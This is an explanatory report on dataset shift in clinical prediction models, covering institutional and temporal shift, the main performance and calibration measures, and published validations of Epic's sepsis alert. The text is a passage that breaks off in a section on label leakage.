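# Dataset shift in clinical prediction models: differences between hospitals and changes over time

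## Clinical prediction models and the two kinds of shift

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that combines several facts about a patient to estimate the risk that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, using methods that range from logistic regression (a standard statistical technique for yes-or-no outcomes) to deep learning. Clinicians then use the estimate to help decide on a biopsy, a referral or a course of antibiotics. This approach assumes that future patients and their records will resemble the past ones. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons to doubt this assumption: patients differ from place to place, measurement methods also differ from place to place, and both change over time.

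A hospital sepsis alert illustrates the parts of such a model. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early fluids and antibiotics save lives. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a simple alert that used five inputs in an emergency department: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cell count and mean arterial pressure. The model used them to calculate the probability of severe sepsis or septic shock, and triggered an alert if it was 5% or more. Over 15 months, the model caught 76.4% of the cases, but only 5.8% of its alerts were correct.

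Commercial alerts follow the same sequence with more inputs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-record company Epic Systems. The model uses 66 features from the electronic health record to give every patient a new score every 15 minutes. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk. When the score passes a threshold, a message prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. Each health system sets its own threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the four health systems studied would have needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch 60% of sepsis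 cases.

### Institutional and operational shift

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the term dataset shift for cases in which a system underperforms because the data it is used on do not match the data it was developed on. This report uses the term for the mismatch alone, since a hospital's patient population can grow older without the predictions getting worse. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of machine learning operations in healthcare, calls a shift "malignant" when it is large enough to degrade the model.

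Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, divide dataset shift by its cause. *Institutional shift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs, or in the relationship between them, that results from deploying the model in a new healthcare institution. Their examples are differences between institutions in patient cohort, equipment and procedures. *Operational shift* is a change in the same distributions or the same relationship that results from the passage of time within one institution, and here the examples are staff levels and expertise, procedures, and the spectrum of diseases that the hospital sees. (All four authors work for or hold equity in a medical device company, and they introduce the terms to argue for REVAFT, a procedure of repeated local testing and retraining. The definitions do not depend on the merits of that procedure.)

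Both lists include procedures, and the statistical part of the two definitions is identically worded. Statisticians classify these changes by form, as covariate, prevalence or concept shift, and any of these forms can occur in either of the two kinds of shift that Hellmeier and colleagues distinguish.

Finlayson and colleagues mention an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area. Rural patients begin to arrive on its wards, and a model developed on city patients now scores them too. This is operational shift, because the hospital changed while the model stayed in place. If the urban hospital instead bought a rural hospital and installed its model there, the model might score rural patients with the same ages and illnesses, but the shift would be institutional because the model would be running at a new site.

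A change of record system can also cause either kind of shift. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a new platform, or even a routine update to an old one, can change the definition of a variable. The model then receives a different quantity under the same name. This is operational shift if the hospital already runs the model. A hospital that imports a model developed on another vendor's records may have the same mismatch from the first day, which is institutional shift. Khattak and colleagues in effect acknowledge this overlap when they list technology as a source of shift "between institutions or over time".

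Classifying shift by cause is useful mostly because the cause determines when anyone can look for the problem. A hospital knows when it will install a model and can test it on its own patients beforehand. Changes over time sometimes have a date too, as mergers and software updates do, but many have none, and they affect a model that clinicians already rely on. One model can also suffer from both kinds of shift. Hellmeier and colleagues attribute the first Epic model's uneven results between hospitals to institutional shift. They attribute the surge of alerts that led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch the model off in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, to operational shift.

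### Measures of performance

Most of the figures that hospitals report about an alert are calculated from four counts: patients with the condition who did or did not trigger it, and patients without the condition who did or did not. Tuttle and colleagues followed 31,951 hospital stays and counted a score of 25 or more as an alert. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of those stays. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 87.6% of the other 30,902. The remaining 12.4% produced about 3,800 false alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 650 of about 4,480, or 14.5%.

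PPV is the figure that nurses and doctors notice, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Across the health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of stays. An alert with a fixed sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 87.6% would have a PPV of about 10% at the lower rate and about 28% at the higher one.

All three measures also change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. The AUROC, which many medical papers call the c-statistic, is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the AUROC was 0.86 when they took the highest relevant score from each stay but 0.62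 when they judged the scores hour by hour, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%. Two published AUROCs for a sepsis alert are therefore comparable only if both studies evaluated the scores in the same way.

Ranking is not enough when a decision rests on the size of the risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates: of the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. Analysts usually summarise it by fitting

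log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

to the new patients. For the calibration intercept they fix *b* at 1 and estimate *a*. An intercept of 0 is ideal, a negative one means that the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive one that it underestimates. For the calibration slope they let *b* vary as well. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for the patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

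The table gives eight invented patients, two of whom develop sepsis. Model B's risks are simply model A's divided by ten.

| Patient | Risk from model A | Risk from model B | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | yes |
| 2 | 80% | 8% | yes |
| 3 | 70% | 7% | no |
| 4 | 60% | 6% | no |
| 5 | 50% | 5% | no |
| 6 | 40% | 4% | no |
| 7 | 30% | 3% | no |
| 8 | 20% | 2% | no |

Both models rank the two sepsis patients above everyone else, so both have an AUROC of 1. But model A's predicted risks add up to 4.4 cases and model B's to 0.44, compared with the actual 2. The calibration intercepts are about −1.65 for A and +1.79 for B. The calibration slope has no finite estimate because both models perfectly separate the eight patients by outcome. With an alert threshold of 50%, model A would flag five patients, three of whom don't have sepsis, and model B would flag nobody.

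Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report a milder case from practice in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They tested ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were both good, but its intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to local rates, can correct this kind of error. It cannot raise the AUROC, because it does not change how the model ranks patients.

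### External validation and silent running

Developers first test a model on patients from the population that supplied the development data, which reveals little about either kind of dataset shift. External validation uses patients from outside that population. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) apply the term both to tests at a different location and to tests at the same location in a later period. Only tests at a different location can reveal institutional shift, so when the two kinds of shift must be distinguished, it is better to reserve the term for tests on patients from an institution that did not supply the development data.

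Most external validations run on stored records. In silent running, a hospital instead connects the model to its live data and records the scores without showing them to clinicians. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent trial", "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" among the names in use. The scores are hidden because clinicians who see a warning may act on it and prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a correct warning look false. Live data are used because they can differ from stored data in ways that nobody thought to check. In *The silent trial* (2022), a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running. The researchers traced the failure to a different spread of ages, a different balance between left and right kidneys, and a new image format.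 After corrections, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Their methods varied widely, and there were no formal guidelines. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a silent trial before a hospital introduces a model in a new clinical setting, which is when institutional shift would appear. A silent trial that ends when the alerts go live cannot detect operational shift that happens later.

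### Two yardsticks for a loss of performance

Suppose that a model's AUROC in a new hospital, or in a later year, is 0.70. Whether that is bad depends on the comparison. One yardstick is the *fall* from the performance that the model had on its development data or in an earlier test. The other is the *gap* to a new model trained on data from the new place or period:

fall = (old model on old data) − (old model on new data)

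gap = (new model on new data) − (old model on new data)

Subtracting one measure from the other leaves the old model's performance on the old data minus the new model's performance on the new data. The two measures therefore disagree whenever the outcome is easier to predict in one setting than in the other, even when each setting has a model trained on its own data.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated data. Even an ideal predictor, derived from the new distribution and so immune to shift, scored differently as the distribution changed. With real patients, a common reason is that they are more alike in one place than in another. If everyone on a ward is about equally ill, their risks are close together and harder for any model to rank. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 article cites a study of 104 models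 for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 at external validation. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the validation patients being more alike. That share may not be typical, because the validation data came from clinical trials, which often select similar patients.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, compared the two measures. They defined 1,010 prediction tasks, each an outcome in a given year between 2015 and 2020, and compared models trained on adjacent years. A test for a fall in AUROC flagged 72 tasks, and a test for a gap between the older model and one trained on the newer data flagged 98. Both tests flagged only 37 tasks. Predicting an abnormal result on a blood-clotting test was one of the 35 tasks with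 a fall but no gap. The 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did no better, and Ji and colleagues suggest that such falls may be chance fluctuation. Predicting a colonoscopy in 2020, when the share of patients who had one dropped from 1.2% to 0.8%, was one of the 61 tasks with a gap but no fall. The 2019 model's AUROC rose that year, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better, so a hospital that checked only for a fall would have found no problem.

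The same disagreement arises between hospitals. *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* (2026) tested a published model on 348 patients at a new site and found an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.78 in the model's earlier validation. The same kind of model refitted to the new site's patients reached only 0.63, or 0.60 after a correction for overfitting. The published model had therefore failed badly compared with its earlier validation, but replacing it with a local one offered almost no gain. Its predicted risks were also wrong, with a calibration slope of 0.57. Recalibration corrected the risks but left the AUROC at 0.62, so comparing AUROCs alone would have missed the only fault that could be fixed.

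The gap also depends on how good the new model is. Only 73 of those 348 patients had the outcome, fewer than the 100 to 200 that rules of thumb recommend for validating a model, let alone training one. A small gap may therefore mean that the old model is still as good as any, or that the hospital has too little data to train a better one. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016) partly avoids this problem with a benchmark, which is the AUROC the old model would have among the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. An observed AUROC below the benchmark means that the model's coefficients fit the new patients poorly, while a low benchmark means that the patients are hard to tell apart by risk. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly divides a fall in performance into a part due to a changed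 relationship between inputs and outcome and parts due to a changed mix of patients.

A fall gives a hospital reason to ask whether the model is still good enough to use, and a gap gives it reason to retrain the model. If the fall is large and ample data show no gap, retraining on the same inputs will not help, so the hospital has to find more informative inputs or do without the model.

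## Why predictions depend on the hospital and the year

A prediction model receives only a hospital's data, so when the same model does well in one hospital and badly in another, the cause must be a difference between their data. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which failed on patients from elsewhere. Twenty years later Tim de Dombal, another pioneer of computer diagnosis, doubted that a program built on one hospital's data would ever work at others. Surveys had found that the frequency of diseases and the way they present vary greatly from place to place. Frequency and presentation are separate terms in the statistical theory, and a change in each has different consequences.

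### The three statistical forms

Statisticians describe a hospital's data by a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs X and outcome Y. For a sepsis alert, X might be a patient's age, temperature and blood results, while Y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

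P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, such as the share of patients who are over 80 or have a fever. P(Y | X) is the risk of the outcome for patients with given inputs, which a prediction model estimates. P(Y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(X | Y) is the mix of inputs among patients with the outcome and among those without it. Each form of shift is a change in one of these factors.

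| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of inputs | the risk for given inputs | Older patients arrive at a hospital whose model learned from younger ones |
| Prevalence shift | how common the outcome is | the inputs seen with and without the outcome | A disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | the risk for given inputs | in the purest case, the mix of inputs | A new treatment saves patients who would have died with the same test results |

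*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth form of shift, in which the prevalence stays the same but the inputs seen with the disease change, for example when a new scanner produces different images of the same lesion. This also changes the risk for given inputs, so it counts as concept shift in the table.

The forms of dataset shift overlap. An influx of older patients changes the mix of inputs and usually raises the prevalence of the outcome too. A prevalence shift changes the risk for given inputs, so it is strictly also a concept shift, but statisticians treat it separately because the change in risk follows a known formula. According to Butler and colleagues, several factors change together more often than not in healthcare.

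The term "label shift" also has two meanings in this literature. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists it, with "target shift" and "global drift", as another name for prevalence shift. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) uses it the same way and credits Storkey with the older name "prior probability shift". But Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, use "label shift" for a change in P(Y | X), which is concept shift. Their example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose one-year relative survival rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013 as treatment improved. The difference matters because a one-line formula corrects prevalence shift, but there is no general correction for concept shift.

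### What a change in prevalence does

Suppose an alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% moves from a hospital where 7.1% of patients develop sepsis to one where 2.2% do, the highest and lowest rates in Wong and colleagues' study. If only the prevalence of sepsis differs, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because sensitivity depends only on patients with sepsis and specificity only on patients without it.

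| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 7.1% | Prevalence 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 71 | 22 |
| Correct alerts | 43 | 13 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| PPV | 31% | 12% |

Staff at the second hospital would see nearly as many alerts as staff at the first (111 versus 136), but only about one in eight would be correct, compared with nearly one in three at the first. The model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals.

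The predicted risks go wrong too, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error. It states that

P(Y=1 | X) / P(Y=0 | X) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(X | Y=1) / P(X | Y=0)]

The left side is the odds of sepsis for a patient with inputs X. The first bracket is the odds of sepsis for an average patient, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical those inputs are of patients with sepsis than of patients without it. A prevalence shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. Dividing the equation for the new hospital by the equation for the old one therefore cancels it:

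new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

The prevalence odds are 0.0764 at 7.1% (0.071/0.929) and 0.0225 at 2.2% (0.022/0.978), and the second is 0.294 times the first. The correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by this ratio, so a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 0.111) becomes about 3.2% (odds of 0.0327), and a predicted 50% becomes about 23%. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 1.22 from every prediction. In this simplest case of recalibration, a model with perfect calibration at the old hospital would have a calibration intercept of −1.22 and a slope of 1 at the new one, with the same AUROC.

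The formula requires the new prevalence, which a hospital may not know until it has recorded enough outcomes. *Comments on Friedman's Method* addresses the case where an analyst has to estimate the prevalence from the new inputs alone. This is possible with the alert above, which flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. Its overall alert rate is therefore 10% plus half the prevalence, so an alert rate of 11.1% implies a prevalence of 2.2%. The hospital can calculate this before it has confirmed any cases.

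Both the correction and this estimate fail if the shift is not a prevalence shift. Suppose a disease affects 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and a model assigns exactly these risks. Older patients make up 10% of one hospital's intake and 30% of another's, so the prevalence is 3.8% at the first hospital and 7.4% at the second. The model is right at both, because only the mix of patients differs. An analyst who applied the correction because of the second hospital's higher prevalence would wrongly raise the older patients' risk from 20% to 34% and the younger patients' from 2% to 4%. The correction also fails if the disease looks different at the new hospital, for instance if patients arrive at an earlier stage, because the likelihood ratio then no longer cancels. *Shift Happens* (2021), which calls the correction a "prior probability adjuster", warns that concept shift is generally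 hard to adapt to because the relationship has changed in an unknown way.

A change in prevalence alone therefore doesn't show whether a shift is a covariate shift or a prevalence shift. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, uses the direction of cause and effect to tell them apart. He defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the way they produce their effects stays the same. In prognosis the inputs are usually causes of the outcome, as age and cholesterol are of a future heart attack. A change in case mix is then a covariate shift, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUROC changes. In diagnosis the disease usually causes the inputs, as a heart attack causes chest pain. A change in case mix is then a prevalence shift, which leaves the AUROC the same but makes the model miscalibrated,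 and the prior-odds correction is the right one. If the inputs and outcome share a cause, as yellow fingers and lung cancer share smoking, calibration and AUROC can both change.

van Amsterdam checked the idea against a registry of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. The AUROC of prognostic models did vary more between studies, as the theory predicts, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, so the test was weak. Many models also fit neither case. An alert based only on temperature, heart rate and other signs that sepsis itself alters is diagnostic in this sense. Once its developers add age or chronic illness, which raise the risk of sepsis beforehand, it combines causes with effects and loses both guarantees.

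### Why covariate shift can still do harm

Covariate shift can make a model's predictions less accurate even if the risk for given inputs stays the same. With unlimited development data, the predictions would remain accurate after the shift, provided that the old and new patients overlapped. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, point out that with limited data a model is most accurate for the kinds of patient who were most common during development, and these may be rare where clinicians use it.

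Their remedy is to give more weight, when fitting the model, to the old patients who resemble the new ones. A separate model first estimates the probability that a patient with given inputs belongs to the new group. Each old patient then receives the weight

weight = [P(new group | X) / P(old group | X)] × (number of old patients / number of new patients)

up to a maximum of 1, while every new patient counts fully. With four old patients for every new one, an old patient whose inputs give a 10% probability of belonging to the new group would receive a weight of (0.1/0.9) × 4, or 0.44.

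Elayan and colleagues tried this on a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. They created the shift by dividing the patients by age. When the age ranges overlapped and the new group had only 20,000 patients, fewer than the 33,123 that a sample-size formula required, weighting gave a calibration slope of 0.98, closer to 1 than the alternatives. With 73,660 new patients, a model trained on the new group alone did slightly better, with a slope of 0.95 against 0.92 for weighting. When the age ranges did not overlap, the weights of the old patients fell almost to zero, so the method did no better than discarding them. Old data helped to the extent that the old patients resembled the new. Because the experiment used one registry and an artificial division, it does not establish how much weighting would help after a real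 move between hospitals or change over time.

### How a hospital's habits enter the data

So far X has stood for the patient's condition, but a model sees only what staff have measured and entered in the record. Lasko and colleagues draw a causal diagram that separates the disease from its record. At its centre is a chain:

causes (C) → disease (Z) → effects (E)

In a heart attack, the disease (Z) is the sudden death of heart muscle. Its causes (C) include a blocked artery and, less directly, diet, exercise and genes. Its effects (E) include chest pain and the release of heart enzymes into the blood. A hospital rarely observes any of these directly. Instead, it has observations (O), such as laboratory results, images, billing codes and clinical notes, which depend on the instruments, reagents and people that produced them. The last set of variables (S) represents decisions about what to record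 and when. For example, a doctor orders an enzyme test if they suspect a heart attack and otherwise leaves that entry blank.

The site (T) affects the causes in this diagram, because diet, age and exposure to infection differ between populations. These differences then change the frequency of the disease and its effects. T also affects the record directly, by influencing how staff make observations, which ones they choose to make and when. Two hospitals with identical patients can therefore produce different data.

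If a model could use the true causes and effects as inputs, knowing the site would add no information about the disease, and the model's predictions would hold everywhere. But the model has to use O, which contains information about T. A powerful model can detect that an X-ray came from a particular machine or that a certain doctor ordered a blood test, and it will use any such pattern that helped to predict the outcome in the development data. Lasko and colleagues object to calling this cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an image and why.

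A model of retinal disease has been cited as evidence that differences in how data are recorded can be enough to make predictions fail. Its error rate for referral decisions was 5.5% on its original type of scanner and 46% on another type. One part of the model converted the raw scan into a map of tissue layers, and a second part made the decision from the map. Retraining only the first part cut the error rate on the new scanner to 3%. The researchers knew which hidden variables mattered and could label them by hand, which is seldom possible with a general health record.

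#### Informative missingness

Clinicians tend to order a test when they suspect an abnormal result, so patients who had the test differ from those who did not. The absence of a measurement therefore carries information about the patient, which statisticians call informative missingness. A model can use the fact that a test was done as a sign of higher risk, whatever the result.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Its doctors measure lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, in 100 patients they suspect of having sepsis, and 40 of them have it. Among the other 900, only 10 have it. A model that used only whether a patient had a lactate result would assign a risk of 40% to patients with a result and 1.1% to the rest, and it would be perfectly calibrated there. A second hospital has the same kind of patients but routinely tests lactate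 in everyone it admits. The model would assign all of them a risk of 40%, when the true rate is 5%. The same thing would happen in the first hospital as soon as it made the test routine.

Real models rely on such patterns. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. They warn that a standard order set, which requests a group of tests together, could therefore inflate risk scores.

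Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) formally define the problem in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. In a "clinical presence shift", the patients and their outcomes stay the same, and only the timing and choice of measurements change. This changes both the mix of recorded inputs (covariate shift) and the risk associated with them (concept shift).

Many developers try to avoid the problem by discarding information about which tests a patient had and when. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this practice on 31,692 intensive care patients from one hospital, where weekend staff ordered fewer tests for patients who went on to do well. They applied models trained on weekday admissions to weekend admissions and compared their C-index, a counterpart of the AUROC for survival times, with that of models trained on weekend admissions. The average difference was 0.016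 for a model that ignored the pattern of testing, and 0.011 for both a model that used the pattern as an input and the researchers' new method. With standard deviations of about 0.01, these differences are too small to rank the methods, but they don't support the belief that ignoring the pattern makes a model safer to use in a new setting.

#### One statistical form, several causes

A hospital can affect the data in several ways, so the form of a shift does not reveal its cause. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The analysts see that the inputs are distributed differently, assume covariate shift and reweight the data, but this doesn't help. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to adjust the measurements. Reweighting also did little in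 a real study, *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*. Models generally did worse when moved between hospitals, and the inputs differed between sites, but correcting for that difference brought almost no improvement. Something other than the mix of recorded inputs was probably responsible, though the weights may also have been poor.

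Admission policy can also create a misleading pattern. In another of Butler and colleagues' examples, severe asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the general population, but either can put a patient in hospital. A specialised hospital admits only serious cases, so its patients without asthma are there because their heart failure is severe. Asthma therefore appears to protect against readmission for heart failure. The pattern is weaker at a community hospital that admits milder cases, so a model trained at the specialised hospital mispredicts their risk. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission would remove the false pattern, but that requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

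The framework makes developers ask where a shift enters before they choose a correction. It offers reasoning and worked cases but no experiments, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete.

### Causes that arise between hospitals, over time or both

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues list fourteen causes of dataset shift, grouped under technology, population and setting, and behaviour. The table regroups them by whether they mainly differ between hospitals, mainly arise over time, or commonly do both.

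| Group | Both | Mainly over time | Mainly between hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | measuring devices; coding systems; record software | | |
| Population and setting | patient demographics; disease incidence | new treatments; seasons; new diseases and other unexpected events | type of clinical practice |
| Behaviour | clinical practice; disease definitions | payment incentives; patients' behaviour; reliance on the model itself | |

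All the technological causes, including scanners, coding systems and record systems, can produce both differences between hospitals and changes over time. One model for detecting hip fractures relied on the make of X-ray scanner, which differs between hospitals and can change when a hospital replaces its machines. In a study of insurance claims from over 18 million adults, cited by Finlayson and colleagues, one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed in prevalence by more than 20% when American providers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases.

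Some causes arise mainly over time, such as changes in payment rules. After the American public insurers introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to give the diagnosis to milder cases. The prior-odds correction would be wrong here because both the frequency of the diagnosis and the kind of patient who received it had changed.

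Only one cause on the list, a move between types of practice, such as from a specialist centre to community care, is mainly a difference between hospitals. This is partly because the list is a checklist for clinicians and committees who oversee models in use, and they mostly need to know what has changed.

### Are the two shifts really one?

Half of the causes fall under "both", which supports a simpler view than dividing shift into institutional and operational. Lasko and colleagues define a site as "a location in time and space". By this definition, the same hospital in 2019 and in 2021 counts as two sites, as do two hospitals in 2019, and T stands for either difference. The invented lactate model fails in the same way and for the same reason whether it moves to a hospital that tests routinely or its own hospital starts testing routinely.

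Other theorists also treat differences between places and changes over time as the same kind of problem. For Butler and colleagues, an "environment" can be a hospital, a period or a combination of the two. Elayan and colleagues present their weighting formula as a correction for change over time because that is easier to explain, but say it applies equally to different places. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, reviewed 18 articles on building models that keep their performance in new populations. They classify the methods by whether they rely on data or on causal knowledge, and by whether they aim at one specific population or a broader one. They do not use separate classes for place and time.

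The unified view is hard to fault as an account of mechanism. Both kinds of shift can involve any arrow in the diagram and take any of the statistical forms. The remedy depends on what has changed, such as a scanner, a prevalence or a treatment, and not on whether it changed between hospitals or between years. Even Hellmeier and colleagues, who introduced the two terms, recommend local validation followed by fine-tuning for both.

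They prescribe different ways to detect the two kinds of shift. For institutional shift, they prescribe a test on the hospital's own historical records. For operational shift, they prescribe repeated tests at fixed intervals, tests after events such as a new procedure or a safety incident, and continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs. To apply the prior-odds correction, a hospital that is about to install a sepsis model can look up last year's sepsis rate. If the rate has just changed, the hospital has to wait for confirmed cases, or estimate the new rate from the model's inputs and assume that nothing else has changed.

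Moving a model to another hospital also tends to change more things at once. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* describes a model that lost accuracy at another hospital, where the mix of operations, the surgical approach and the processing of blood pressure data all differed from those in development. The researchers could not determine how much each difference had contributed. A software update within one hospital leaves the patients, staff and equipment much as they were, so comparing the weeks before and after is more likely to isolate the cause. However, a pandemic can change patients, staffing and testing at a single hospital within weeks.

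One cause of shift over time is, by definition, absent at a hospital that has not yet installed the model. Once clinicians use a model, it can change their decisions and, as a result, the data it later receives.

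## One sepsis model observed in many hospitals

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it, so researchers could observe how the same formula performed with different patients, staff and records. Hellmeier and colleagues attribute its uneven results to institutional shift, but the studies also differed in how they defined sepsis, which scores they counted and which kinds of patient they included. Any of these choices can change an AUROC about as much as a change of hospital can.

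### Version 1

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a penalised logistic regression, which penalises large coefficients to discourage fitting chance patterns in the development data. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's documentation gives an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

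The first large external validation, at the University of Michigan's hospital, covered 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it correctly flagged. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics promptly. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study.

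Patrick Lyons and colleagues then compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results, which the table lists in order of sepsis rate.

| Hospital | C | I | G | H | F | D | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
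| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. In the table, the link between higher sepsis rates and worse performance depends on the hospitals with the lowest and highest rates. Among the other five, AUROC was generally higher where sepsis was more common. The study period coincided with the pandemic, so changes over time may account for some of the differences.

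Patel and colleagues pooled the published AUROCs of version 1 and obtained an average of 0.65, well below Epic's range. Nine of the 11 entries come from Lyons's network, and the other two come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping years. The average therefore represents two organisations, and the AUROCs range from 0.54 to 0.72, so it is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital.

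*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Doctors in emergency departments see patients before anyone has sorted them by diagnosis. The PPV was 7.6% for sepsis that began within six hours of the alert and 31.4% for sepsis at any time in the stay. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

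Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that the model did poorly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and often poor, differed from those in Epic's development data. But they did not compare the alert's accuracy between groups, and they defined sepsis differently from Epic, so their results are consistent with institutional shift but do not establish it.

### Doctors' orders as inputs

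Late alerts can make a model look accurate, and version 1 was prone to this problem because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. The order raises the patient's score, and when the patient meets the criteria an hour later, the high score counts as a correct prediction. This is called label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome, in this case the doctor's suspicion.

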